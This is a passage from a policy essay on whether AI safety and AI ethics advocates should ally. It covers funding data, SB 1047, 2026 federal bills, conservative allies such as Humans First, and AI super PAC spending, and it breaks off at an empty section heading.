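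The growth of safety research is also a poor measure of interest in extinction risk. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability (how models work internally), red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended, all of which companies can use on current products. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with controlling untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. But few of the researchers who entered the field turned to the harms that concern the ethics camp. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

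The data on grants are much thinner. Grunewald collected a few by the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics:

- In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year.
- Ford gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023.

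In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. These figures make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. But the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR are among the best-known organisations in the field, and a small group that lost a grant would not appear in the list. Grunewald acknowledges that foundations can take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities. Humanity AI has since promised $500 million, which suggests that large donors have not abandoned the ethics camp, though it doesn't show what they would have given without the warnings of catastrophe.

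On the safety side, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute received over $600 million for work on existential risk. It dates the gift to 2024, but that is the year of the news story it cites, so the money may have arrived earlier. The gift took money from AI ethics only if the donor would otherwise have supported AI ethics. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have funded research on pandemics or nuclear war.

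No good data exist on whether grants to one camp displaced grants to the other. The most useful evidence would come from funders that support both from a fixed budget, such as a public research council or a university department with one post to fill. If their spending on safety rose after 2023 and their spending on ethics fell, while similar funders that ignored the warnings of catastrophe kept supporting ethics, that would be good evidence that the warnings drew money away from ethics.

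### What remains of the objection

Hoes and Gilardi's results leave little support for the claim that extinction warnings make the public care less about present harms. Ethics advocates may be right that the warnings divert policymakers' time and research money, but those claims remain largely untested. Their objections about legitimacy and industry framing do not depend on whether the warnings distract anyone.

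Grunewald came to think the dispute was really about how large the risks are, which the camps already disagree about. Researchers could use data on hearings and grants to measure how much attention moved away from present harms, but not to determine whether it should have moved.

A coalition would also have to combine messages that Hoes and Gilardi showed to separate groups of people. An ethics group considering an alliance could test a joint press release on readers to see whether they remember the part about present harms.

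## Would a broad coalition dilute the effort against catastrophic risk?

Some AI safety advocates fear that preventing catastrophe, their first priority, would lose attention, money, bargaining power or legal force once a single coalition took on other aims. The public could stop hearing about catastrophic risk. Negotiators could trade away the clause on catastrophic risk before any other. Legislators could replace rules on frontier models with rules on how people use AI. And advocates who fear one kind of AI could become known as opponents of all AI.

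### Losing the message or the clause

In September 2024 SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union, urged Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk that he vetoed later that month. In its letter, the union complained about fake pornographic images of its members, which the bill did not address. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten that the letter made the union sound willing to back almost any law against AI. A governor can satisfy such an ally without acting on catastrophic risk. Newsom signed two bills on AI in entertainment at the union's headquarters, also that month.

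The letter probably didn't harm SB 1047, and an influential union is a useful ally. Alexander adds that a later open letter focused more on existential risk. But if most of a bill's supporters talk about other issues, legislators may not realise which clause is essential to the campaign.

Bargaining could do more damage. Suppose a coalition backs a bill with three parts: safety tests for frontier models, audits of hiring software, and protections for children who use chatbots. The committee chair has the votes for only two. Bereaved parents have testified for the chatbot rules, and unions for the hiring audits. The safety tests guard against something that hasn't happened yet, and the richest companies oppose them. So the coalition drops the tests, and most of its members celebrate when the bill passes. The safety groups have spent a year's budget on a law that does nothing about their main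 concern, and legislators may feel they have dealt with AI.

In one recent case in Congress, ethics advocates were the ones who lost out. In April 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a House bill based on the recommendations of a bipartisan task force. The bill supported AI research, standards and education but, according to CNA's *US lawmakers take on AI chatbots, fraud in new bills*, left out more divisive issues, such as the use of AI in housing and employment decisions. If legislators drop whatever divides them most, a closely divided Congress may be more likely to drop measures against discrimination than measures against catastrophe. Safety groups and ethics groups therefore have equal reason to want their partners to promise to refuse any deal that excludes the other side's issues.

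### Rules on uses in place of rules on models

A rule on uses might require a bank to check its lending software for bias before relying on it. A rule on frontier models applies to the developer before any customer is involved, and it covers the model however people later use it. Ethics advocates often want rules on uses because the harm they document happens at banks and employers.

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom favoured rules on how AI is used. He objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even basic functions if a large system performed them. Fortune (2024) reported that he asked for a future bill covering only AI that makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data in high-risk environments.

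Zvi Mowshowitz replied on his blog, thezvi, that such a bill would do essentially nothing about existential risk. Once a very capable model is public, people can use it for almost any purpose. If the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can take it back. Alexander gave the example of al-Qaeda adapting one of Meta's models for terrorism. A California rule on uses would apply to al-Qaeda, which is unlikely to comply, and would require nothing of Meta, which could have prevented the harm.

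This is a convincing argument against relying on rules about uses to prevent a catastrophe, but it's no reason to oppose them. A state can make banks check their lending software and also make developers test for dangerous abilities. The effort against catastrophic risk loses only if the first kind of rule replaces the second. In 2024 the governor asked for such a replacement, so safety advocates would have faced that request even if they had never spoken to an ethics group. A coalition could guard against a replacement by putting the two kinds of rule in separate parts of the bill, each with its own definitions, so that an amendment to one left the other intact.

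### The exchange after the veto

Rob Wiblin is a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, which has ties to effective altruism. After the veto of SB 1047, a narrow bill on frontier models, he asked on X whether people worried about existential risk should join a "popular front" for an omnibus bill. That bill would include SB 1047 and add rules on disinformation, AI ethics, the safety of current systems and the concerns of unions and actors. The term "popular front" comes from the 1930s, when communists, socialists and liberals in several countries formed alliances against fascism.

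Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who had opposed SB 1047, took this as a sign that some of its supporters wanted revenge. He responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* the day after the veto. He thought a popular front might well succeed, since the public distrusted AI and politicians were eager to regulate it, but he hoped safety advocates would refuse to join. He saw them as mostly pro-science, optimistic about technology and sceptical of heavy state intervention, and thought they had recognised the importance of AI long before others. He believed an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation would turn them into one more left-wing cause.

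Ball pointed out that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited more than one hundred SAG-AFTRA members to support it. Some of them dismissed the possibility of catastrophe. Ball believed they backed the bill because they disliked AI in general.

Ball also feared the laws such an alliance would write. Under an order from Newsom, companies seeking state contracts already had to document their uses of generative AI. Ball imagined similar paperwork for every new use of a computer, where businesses would have to show each time that they weren't harming anyone's access to housing, credit or health care. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on audits of frontier models, whistleblower protection and transparency, instead of passing an omnibus bill. He was confident that serious work on any one of these would lead to something sensible, though he admitted he might be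 "hopelessly naïve".

Alexander was more open to the alliance. He wrote that a year earlier he would have told Ball not to worry, because the left would never have accepted people like him. Coverage of SB 1047 in the socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs had surprised him. He thought both sides had moved. Safety advocates now also worried about bioterrorism, wars between great powers and inequality, while some socialists had stopped dismissing AI's abilities as hype. In the fight over the bill, safety advocates had also shown they were willing to oppose large technology companies, and he wondered whether doubts about this had been the main obstacle.

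Alexander compared such an alliance to the one that the United States and its European allies made with "unsavory socialists" to defeat the Nazis, without giving up capitalism or democracy. He advised comparing what Ball and the socialists each offered and taking the better deal. He doubted that Ball's offer would be worth much, because supporters had already weakened SB 1047 considerably, and the industry had ignored the concessions and predicted disaster anyway. He answered the idea of weakening the bill further with a socialist saying, "That already was the compromise", and thought Ball would have to show that some of the bill's opponents would support a slightly weaker version.

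Neither man could deliver the deal he described. Ball didn't speak for the companies that had lobbied against SB 1047, and support from two magazines doesn't guarantee a union's support or a legislator's vote. Alexander himself notes that Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, is an effective altruist, so the article is weaker evidence that socialists had changed their minds.

Ball also disagreed with Wiblin about SB 1047, which had just failed. Wiblin had called the bill narrow, but Ball called it sweeping because, besides liability, it covered audits, whistleblowers, identity checks on data centres' customers and a public computing cluster. The cluster, CalCompute, came from Economic Security Project Action, a progressive non-profit that wanted academics to have affordable computing power. Alexander reports that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wishes with those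 of the safety groups. SB 1047 therefore already combined the two sides' demands to a modest extent, and it still dealt mainly with catastrophic risk. This weakens the idea that adding a partner's demand must dilute a bill.

Ball's point about identity is harder to answer. A safety group's researchers may have joined because they hope advanced AI will one day cure diseases, and want it built carefully. If the group's partners campaign to keep AI out of hospitals, it must either oppose them in public or let people assume it agrees. Some of its researchers might then leave, and engineers at AI companies might stop confiding in it. It could also lose allies on the right. Alexander's wartime comparison suggests a way to avoid this. The United States and the Soviet Union fought a shared enemy without sharing a programme, which supports an alliance for one fight better than the lasting front Ball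 feared.

### One demand, open to everyone

In *Keep the Coalition Large*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead for a single demand, a ban on superintelligence. Some people had urged them to oppose AI art and robotic weapons as well, because "anti-AI" is a simpler message than "anti-superintelligence". They rejected this advice so that both an illustrator who hates image generators and one who uses them every day could join.

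This makes the coalition broad in membership but narrow in programme, whereas Wiblin's popular front would be broad in both. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a long list of demands to shrink the membership, because each new demand excludes the people who disagree with it. If each added demand drove away a tenth of the remaining members, five would drive away about 41% of the original members. But a new demand can also attract people, which is the case for a popular front, so the coalition would grow if more people joined than left.

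A narrow programme can still be drastic. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes a new group called Irreplaceable, which is spending at least a million dollars on a campaign to halt all frontier AI development. The group models itself on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, which also had a single demand. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ball's separate bills on transparency or whistleblowers would be just as narrow but far milder.

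A letter to Senate leaders in September 2026 comes close to the same model with more modest demands. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published it with the signatures of 20 organisations (ARI, 2026). These included safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Economic Security Project Action, the children's group Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations of advanced models, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. They said that whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots deserved attention, but left them out of their minimum demands.

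Groups with very different priorities endorsed the letter's programme, which is mainly about frontier models. But signing a letter takes little effort, and they might not keep insisting on that programme through months of negotiation. The ethics camp's research organisations, DAIR, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, didn't sign. The letter's second paragraph says that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity", a claim that some scholars in that camp would never endorse.

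A coalition with a single demand may also look unfair to ethics groups, since the demand does nothing for a tenant whom an algorithm has wrongly rejected. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the tenant also has an interest in humanity's survival. That is true, but it will persuade only people who believe superintelligence threatens humanity. The coalition offers everyone else little in return for their support.

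### When a broad bill is worth more

A safety group choosing between a narrow bill and a broad one can compare their expected values. It should prefer the broad bill if

chance that the broad bill passes × its value > chance that the narrow bill passes × its value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group focused on catastrophic risk values a narrow bill on frontier models at 10 and gives it a 30% chance of passing. (Prediction markets gave SB 1047 a 33% chance on the day before the veto, according to Alexander.) A broad bill has a weaker clause on frontier models, so the group values it at only 7, but lobbying by unions and consumer groups raises its chance of passing to 50%. The narrow bill has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the broad one 0.5 × 7 = 3.5, so the group should join the coalition.

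If the broad bill's value falls to 6, its expected value is 0.5 × 6 = 3, the same as the narrow bill's. Below that, the group should campaign for the narrow bill, so it can accept only a little weakening of its clause. If the value stays at 7, the broad bill needs at least a 43% chance of passing to match the narrow one.

The calculation assumes that the coalition's bill reaches the governor unchanged. Suppose the group values the bill at 1 without the frontier clause. If there is a one-in-six chance that legislators remove that clause, the average value of the broad bill, when it passes, falls from 7 to 6 and its advantage disappears. So a safety group should worry about losing the clause in bargaining, even if the draft looks excellent.

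The calculation also assumes a single vote, although campaigners can try again the following year. The next table shows the results if every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the others.

| Attempts | Narrow bill: chance of passing | Narrow bill: expected value | Broad bill: chance of passing | Broad bill: expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.0 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 2 | 51% | 5.1 | 75% | 5.3 |
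| 3 | 66% | 6.6 | 88% | 6.1 |

With three attempts, the narrow bill is the better choice, because both bills are likely to pass eventually and the narrow one is worth more when it does. Advocates who can wait therefore have reason to campaign for the narrow bill, while those who expect a catastrophe within a few years have more reason to take the broad bill now. But real attempts aren't independent. Legislators who rejected a bill last year may reject it again for the same reasons, or a frightening incident may change many minds at once.

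Other omissions could matter more. A weak law can have a negative value if it blocks a better one. A campaign can also change the group's reputation and relationships, whether or not the bill passes. The two camps will also value the same bill differently. An ethics group might put the narrow bill at 2 and the broad one at 8, so it would gain much more from the coalition than the safety group would. The safety group could use this to insist on a stronger frontier clause as a condition of joining.

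### How much a federal law should cover

In 2026 members of Congress faced this choice over federal legislation. Brad Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation and co-founded Public First Action, a campaign group backed by Anthropic. In a September article in the Hindustan Times, he argued that advocates of regulation might have to compromise to win support from both parties. They might have to give ground on how easily the government could shut down a dangerous model, and on whether a bill should cover only existential risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots.

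The House began with a broad proposal, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June. It covered cybersecurity, education, research and the workforce as well as catastrophic risk. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed it. They may have objected to more than its breadth, because the 269-page draft also included preemption, which would let federal law override state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a three-year freeze under which states could still regulate how people use AI, but not how companies build it.

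Obernolte and Trahan soon turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would require independent audits of the largest developers, and Obernolte's office presented it as a targeted approach. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties.

But even a bill limited to catastrophic risk can affect present harms. ARI warned that the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, though meant only for state laws on catastrophic risk, might also override laws that protect patients and consumers. The clause would take effect immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace state oversight would take years to set up. An ethics group that stayed neutral because the bill wasn't about its issues could have lost state protections it relied on.

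Senate negotiators started with a narrow bill. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Cruz described the bill's subject even more narrowly, as biological or nuclear threats. The negotiators also considered blocking state laws on some of the same risks. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, publicly raised concerns, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. Despite the bill's narrow subject, the talks were at a standstill by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

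On 7 October Cantwell released a broader framework. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* lists safety standards and continuous testing for systems that could cause a catastrophe, along with protections for children and workers. Cantwell also wants human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Both camps could find their main concerns in the framework. A House Democrat released a separate draft the same day that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

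Anthropic proposed a narrow law. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would let the government ask a judge to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would override some state laws too. Ethics advocates who distrust the industry's framing will notice that an AI company wrote a bill about catastrophe that doesn't address discrimination, though that doesn't make its safety tests useless.

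Supporters of separate laws can point to the GUARD Act, which would require chatbots to check users' ages and ban minors from companion platforms. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved it on 30 April (Nhando 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*). Tying the bill to a dispute over frontier models could have delayed it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made a similar objection to Senator Marsha Blackburn's omnibus draft, complaining that it combined chatbot rules with controversial changes to online platform law, some of them barely related to AI (ITIF 2026). But because child protection is popular, safety advocates also have a reason to include it in their bill, where it could win votes for the less popular parts.

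Separate bills are an option only if legislators will pass more than one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes the same conflict in Britain between preventing future catastrophe and dealing with present harm. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said he won't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". If a government is reluctant to pass even one AI law, each camp has a strong reason to get its demands into any bill that is introduced.

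The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but this didn't settle the question. A spokeswoman for Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, promised "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the House, Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that she might proceed without Obernolte. In early December, AP found no clear consensus on preemption or on which ideas would make it into a final bill.

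President Trump can veto any bill Congress passes. In March the White House asked Congress to protect children, limit electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. None of these is about catastrophic risk, so a bill on that subject alone would include nothing the White House asked for. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's requests, though he thought it would be hard to do this and still satisfy their own voters. If he is right, including rules on children's chatbots may help get a frontier safety clause signed.

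## Would joining with the ethics camp cost safety advocates their allies on the right?

Some fear that a formal coalition with the ethics camp would drive away safety advocates' allies on the right, because many conservatives see AI ethics as a progressive cause and might come to see catastrophic risk as one too. Dean Ball raised the same worry after the veto of SB 1047. Safety advocates have a practical reason to keep these allies, since overriding a veto by President Trump would take a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress.

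### How a cause becomes partisan

*Preventing AI Safety Politicization*, a post addressed to effective altruists, states the fear most directly. It calls AI ethics "left-coded" and says that association with it is one of the most likely ways AI safety could soon become partisan. Its main example is gun control, which American policymakers once treated mostly as a matter of crime and public safety. In 1977 the National Rifle Association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and guns became part of party identity. States then passed more extreme laws in both directions. If one party defined itself against AI safety, it could repeal the rules on frontier models whenever it won power.

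The post advises safety advocates to stay out of a joint movement without appearing to oppose the ethics camp or compete with it for attention. Its author claims no expertise in the subject. The gun example is less bleak than it first appears, because voters in both parties still widely support some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders.

Conservative suspicion of the word "safety" goes back to disputes over chatbots and image generators. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) explains that a developer might adjust an image generator to stop it from showing only white professionals, then find that it produced Black founding fathers. Many on the right took such results as proof that AI had become "woke", and Elon Musk led an effort to redefine AI safety as the removal of these guardrails. Because the guardrails dealt with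 bias, a central concern of the ethics camp, joining the two camps could revive the dispute.

*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, a post on LessWrong, compares AI safety with climate change. Climate campaigners appealed to people's concern for their children, but their remedies threatened particular industries, which spent decades and billions of dollars presenting the cause as left-wing. Activists then helped those industries by taking positions on many unrelated issues. The author wants safety advocates to campaign for what their aim requires, such as treaties and licensing, and to keep quiet about issues like housing and the Middle East. Discrimination by hiring software is harder to place, because it is an AI issue but a treaty on superintelligence doesn't depend on it.

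One commenter replied that avoiding the left had already harmed the safety movement. Without the left's suspicion of commercial motives, the commenter argued, idealists had joined AI companies that then raced one another. The commenter wanted the movement to shift left because they expected catastrophe to come through an extreme concentration of power. The author answered that much of the left thinks AI doesn't work, which makes it a strange partner for people who fear AI will work too well, and named Republicans who worry about AI, including Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron DeSantis. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, another safety advocate agrees that a split between left and right would mean "a lot of trouble", but has no interest in pretending to be conservative.

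These posts make a plausible case, but none of them identifies a Republican whom the ethics camp drove away.

### What puts conservatives off

Conservative critics hardly mention ethics groups when they explain why they distrust AI safety. Their main target in 2026 was Humans First, which organises conservatives against the AI industry. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, the publisher Jordan Schachtel calls it a front for effective altruists, whose donors he describes as Bay Area progressives. He thinks "safety" is a polite word for censorship, because the same people would decide which of an AI system's answers count as harmful. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Schachtel also advises Innovation Council Action.

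In *Fake MAGA?*, published by the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien objects to the group's staff and tools. One organiser had worked for the Sunrise Movement, a climate group, and another had turned out voters for Kamala Harris. The group also used an organising platform meant for progressive causes. The Bull Moose Project, which describes its politics as America First, accuses effective altruists of hiring Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover", according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026).

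Free-market conservatives have a different complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) opposes any requirement that officials approve a model before release, and argues that similar requirements have held back promising medicines. A safety group couldn't satisfy this critic by choosing different partners, because the critic objects to its main demand.

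Safety groups are already accused of being left-wing because of their donors, their staff and their wish to regulate. Avoiding the ethics camp won't end that accusation, but an alliance could make it more credible. Schachtel's claim of censorship is far-fetched when the proposal is to test whether a model helps people build biological weapons. If the same bill also required developers to reduce biased answers, he could cite that requirement as evidence.

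### What the right's critics share with the ethics camp

Many critics of AI on the right start from present harms. In *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said Trump should listen to child-safety campaigners, religious Americans and workers. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has warned his podcast audience about lost jobs. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults take their own lives.

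Republicans and Democrats have also found common ground in legislatures. Lawfare notes that the Republican Josh Hawley has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on competition law, and Marsha Blackburn with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal on children's online safety. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, hopes to join libertarian Republicans in closing loopholes in surveillance law. Republicans in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have joined Democrats on bills to restrict AI surveillance.

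Democratic and Republican voters are similarly uneasy about AI. Transformer cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, so the Pew poll is safer to rely on, though it measures unease, not support for any law.

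How working with the ethics camp would affect safety advocates' support on the right thus depends on the issue. A joint bill on children's chatbots or the sale of personal data could bring in conservatives who care little about extinction. These conservatives don't list racial discrimination among their concerns, and it is the subject of the old quarrel over "woke" AI. A single coalition would have to campaign on all of these issues, whereas alliances on single issues could take them one at a time.

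### A joint organisation that lasted weeks

Humans First began as an attempt to put the left and right in one organisation. Two people from the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026, and the centre lent it start-up money. It launched in March with two branches. Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, led the right-wing branch, and Alexander McCoy, a progressive organiser, led the left-wing one. In April Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair, and the left-wing branch began to form its own organisation.

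Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the joint body was a great idea in theory but "it just wasn't going to work", because the two sides used different words and methods. She also told Transformer that organisers need their own members' trust, and that her members would disagree with the left's about Trump and Harris. Transformer, whose main funder also gave the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million, thinks attacks by people close to the president played a significant part as well. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who helped found the group, left because of the split.

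Dropping the left didn't win over the group's critics. If anything, the attacks grew fiercer, especially after the group began organising protests against data centres. A person familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House "at all". This offers little encouragement to safety advocates who hope that distance from progressives will make them acceptable to Trump's circle.

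At one of the protests, in Kenilworth, New Jersey, Democrats and Republicans marched together against a planned data centre. A few progressives had written beforehand to ask about the group's conservative ties, but most of the protesters Transformer met knew little about the group beyond its name. They could protest together for an afternoon without belonging to the same organisation. But McCoy's side consisted of party and climate organisers, so the split is better evidence about coalitions between left and right than about a coalition with ethics scholars, many of whom have never done that kind of organising.

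Other conservative allies have kept their own organisations. Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party veteran, leads the Alliance for Secure AI, a bipartisan non-profit that educates the public about advanced AI. It has shown different advertisements to different political audiences. It also counts jobs lost to AI and has criticised Meta and OpenAI over harm to children, so a group with a conservative leader can warn about both advanced AI and current harms. The Institute for Family Studies joined consumer groups in signing the September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. Signing committed it to the letter's three demands, but not to those groups' other views.

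### The May 2026 letter and the White House

On 18 May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies sent him a letter asking him to require testing of powerful AI models. Humans First organised the letter, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published. The signatories asked for government approval before companies deploy potentially dangerous frontier models, and compared AI with nuclear systems and aviation. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon, Kremer, Steinhauser and Toscano among them, along with Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and dozens of pastors and local activists.

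Most of the dangers the letter names are ones the safety camp warns about, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Its complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public is closer to the ethics camp's arguments and resembles DAIR's reply to the pause letter. The signatories combined both camps' arguments without involving the ethics camp's organisations or using its vocabulary.

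The sixty loyal allies wanted more than the White House was willing to give. Axios reported that the prevailing view there favoured light regulation and removing most state AI laws, and that even officials who supported testing had backed away from government approval. The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret* reports that Trump called off the signing of an AI order at the last minute on 21 May. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that he signed an order in early June, but it expanded voluntary testing. The allies failed to get a mandate even though they had no visible progressive partners.

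Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs* that a turn against AI would set the technology investors in Trump's coalition against its populists, a conflict that has nothing to do with AI ethics. The balance between the two groups can change. Two of the administration's strongest opponents of AI regulation, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had stepped back by the summer, and the administration had put export controls on models it considered dangerous, according to Transformer.

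### The fight over state laws

The best evidence that conservatives will vote with both camps comes from the fight over preempting state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz and other Republicans tried to use the summer 2025 budget bill to impose a moratorium on these laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, told Weigel that people wanted AI but also protection from abuse. The Alliance for Secure AI also opposed the moratorium. When the idea returned that November, the Georgia Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene objected that states must keep the right to make their own laws.

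The opponents had no common programme. Some cared about children or workers, some about catastrophic risk, and some about states' rights on any subject. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, meaning that people support the same outcome without agreeing on the reasons. Republicans joined it even though it also left states free to ban discrimination by algorithms. This is some evidence against the fear that conservatives will abandon any cause that benefits the ethics camp.

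The tally probably exaggerates their commitment. Senators who expect to lose often vote with the majority, and within months the party was openly divided over a new ban. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one. Greene and an ethics group can both support leaving the matter to the states, but they would have to agree on much more to write a federal law on hiring software.

After Congress refused to stop states from regulating AI, Trump tried to do so by executive order in December 2025. The order told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them, according to Sanders and Schneier's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026). They think it "neutered" the states. That overstates its effect, because an executive order can't repeal a state law and the states can fight the lawsuits in court. Some Republicans also kept defying the White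 House. Doug Fiefia won a seat in the Utah Senate after months of public defiance on AI safety, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). In Florida, Byron Donalds, who won the governorship in November, came out in favour of state AI rules even though an industry group had spent over $2 million to support him.

### What the campaign money was for

That industry group was Leading the Future, one of several networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. In *The AI factions* (2026), Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute sorts AI politics into six factions: the tech right, AI safety, AI ethics, AI populists, MAGA populists and pragmatists. Gage puts Public First in the safety faction, and Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together among the AI populists, who campaign against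 the industry's power over work, children and communities. This is one organisation's classification, and the spending tracker Gage relies on uses only two groups, "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety".

| Network | Main backers | Aim | Results in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who invest in AI companies; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | One light federal law in place of state laws | Won mostly safe seats; lost most of its riskier bets |
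| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules on frontier models, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and two organisations of teachers and professors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All five of its targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors, by Gage's account | Make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry | All six of its targets lost |

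Public First was built to keep AI safety from becoming partisan. Its founders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Stewart also chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank where Ball was a visiting fellow (America First Policy Institute, 2025, *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team*). Public First supports Democrats through one committee, Jobs and Democracy, and Republicans through another, Defending Our Values, so each can speak to its own voters. It also has a third, bipartisan committee, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

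In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's non-profit, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). The company had given nothing more by 30 June, but Scripps News later reported in *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* that it had provided half of the non-profit's $80 million, which matches Gage's figure of $40 million. The safety camp's link to Republicans thus depends heavily on an AI company's money. An ethics group that formally joined Public First would have to explain this to its supporters, many of whom already suspect that the industry is behind AI safety.

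Estimates of the networks' spending vary by source. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms. NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million but gives no source. Federal filings show smaller sums. According to the tracker Gage cites, AI-focused super PACs had reported $72.3 million in independent expenditures by 6 November. The industry side accounted for $27.9 million of that, and safety and populist groups combined for $44.4 million.

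The filings cover independent expenditures, which pay for appeals to vote for or against a candidate, so they probably leave out much other political spending. For example, Public First transferred $3 million to a separate committee supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The committees still had reports to file after the election.

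### Why the November results can't settle the question

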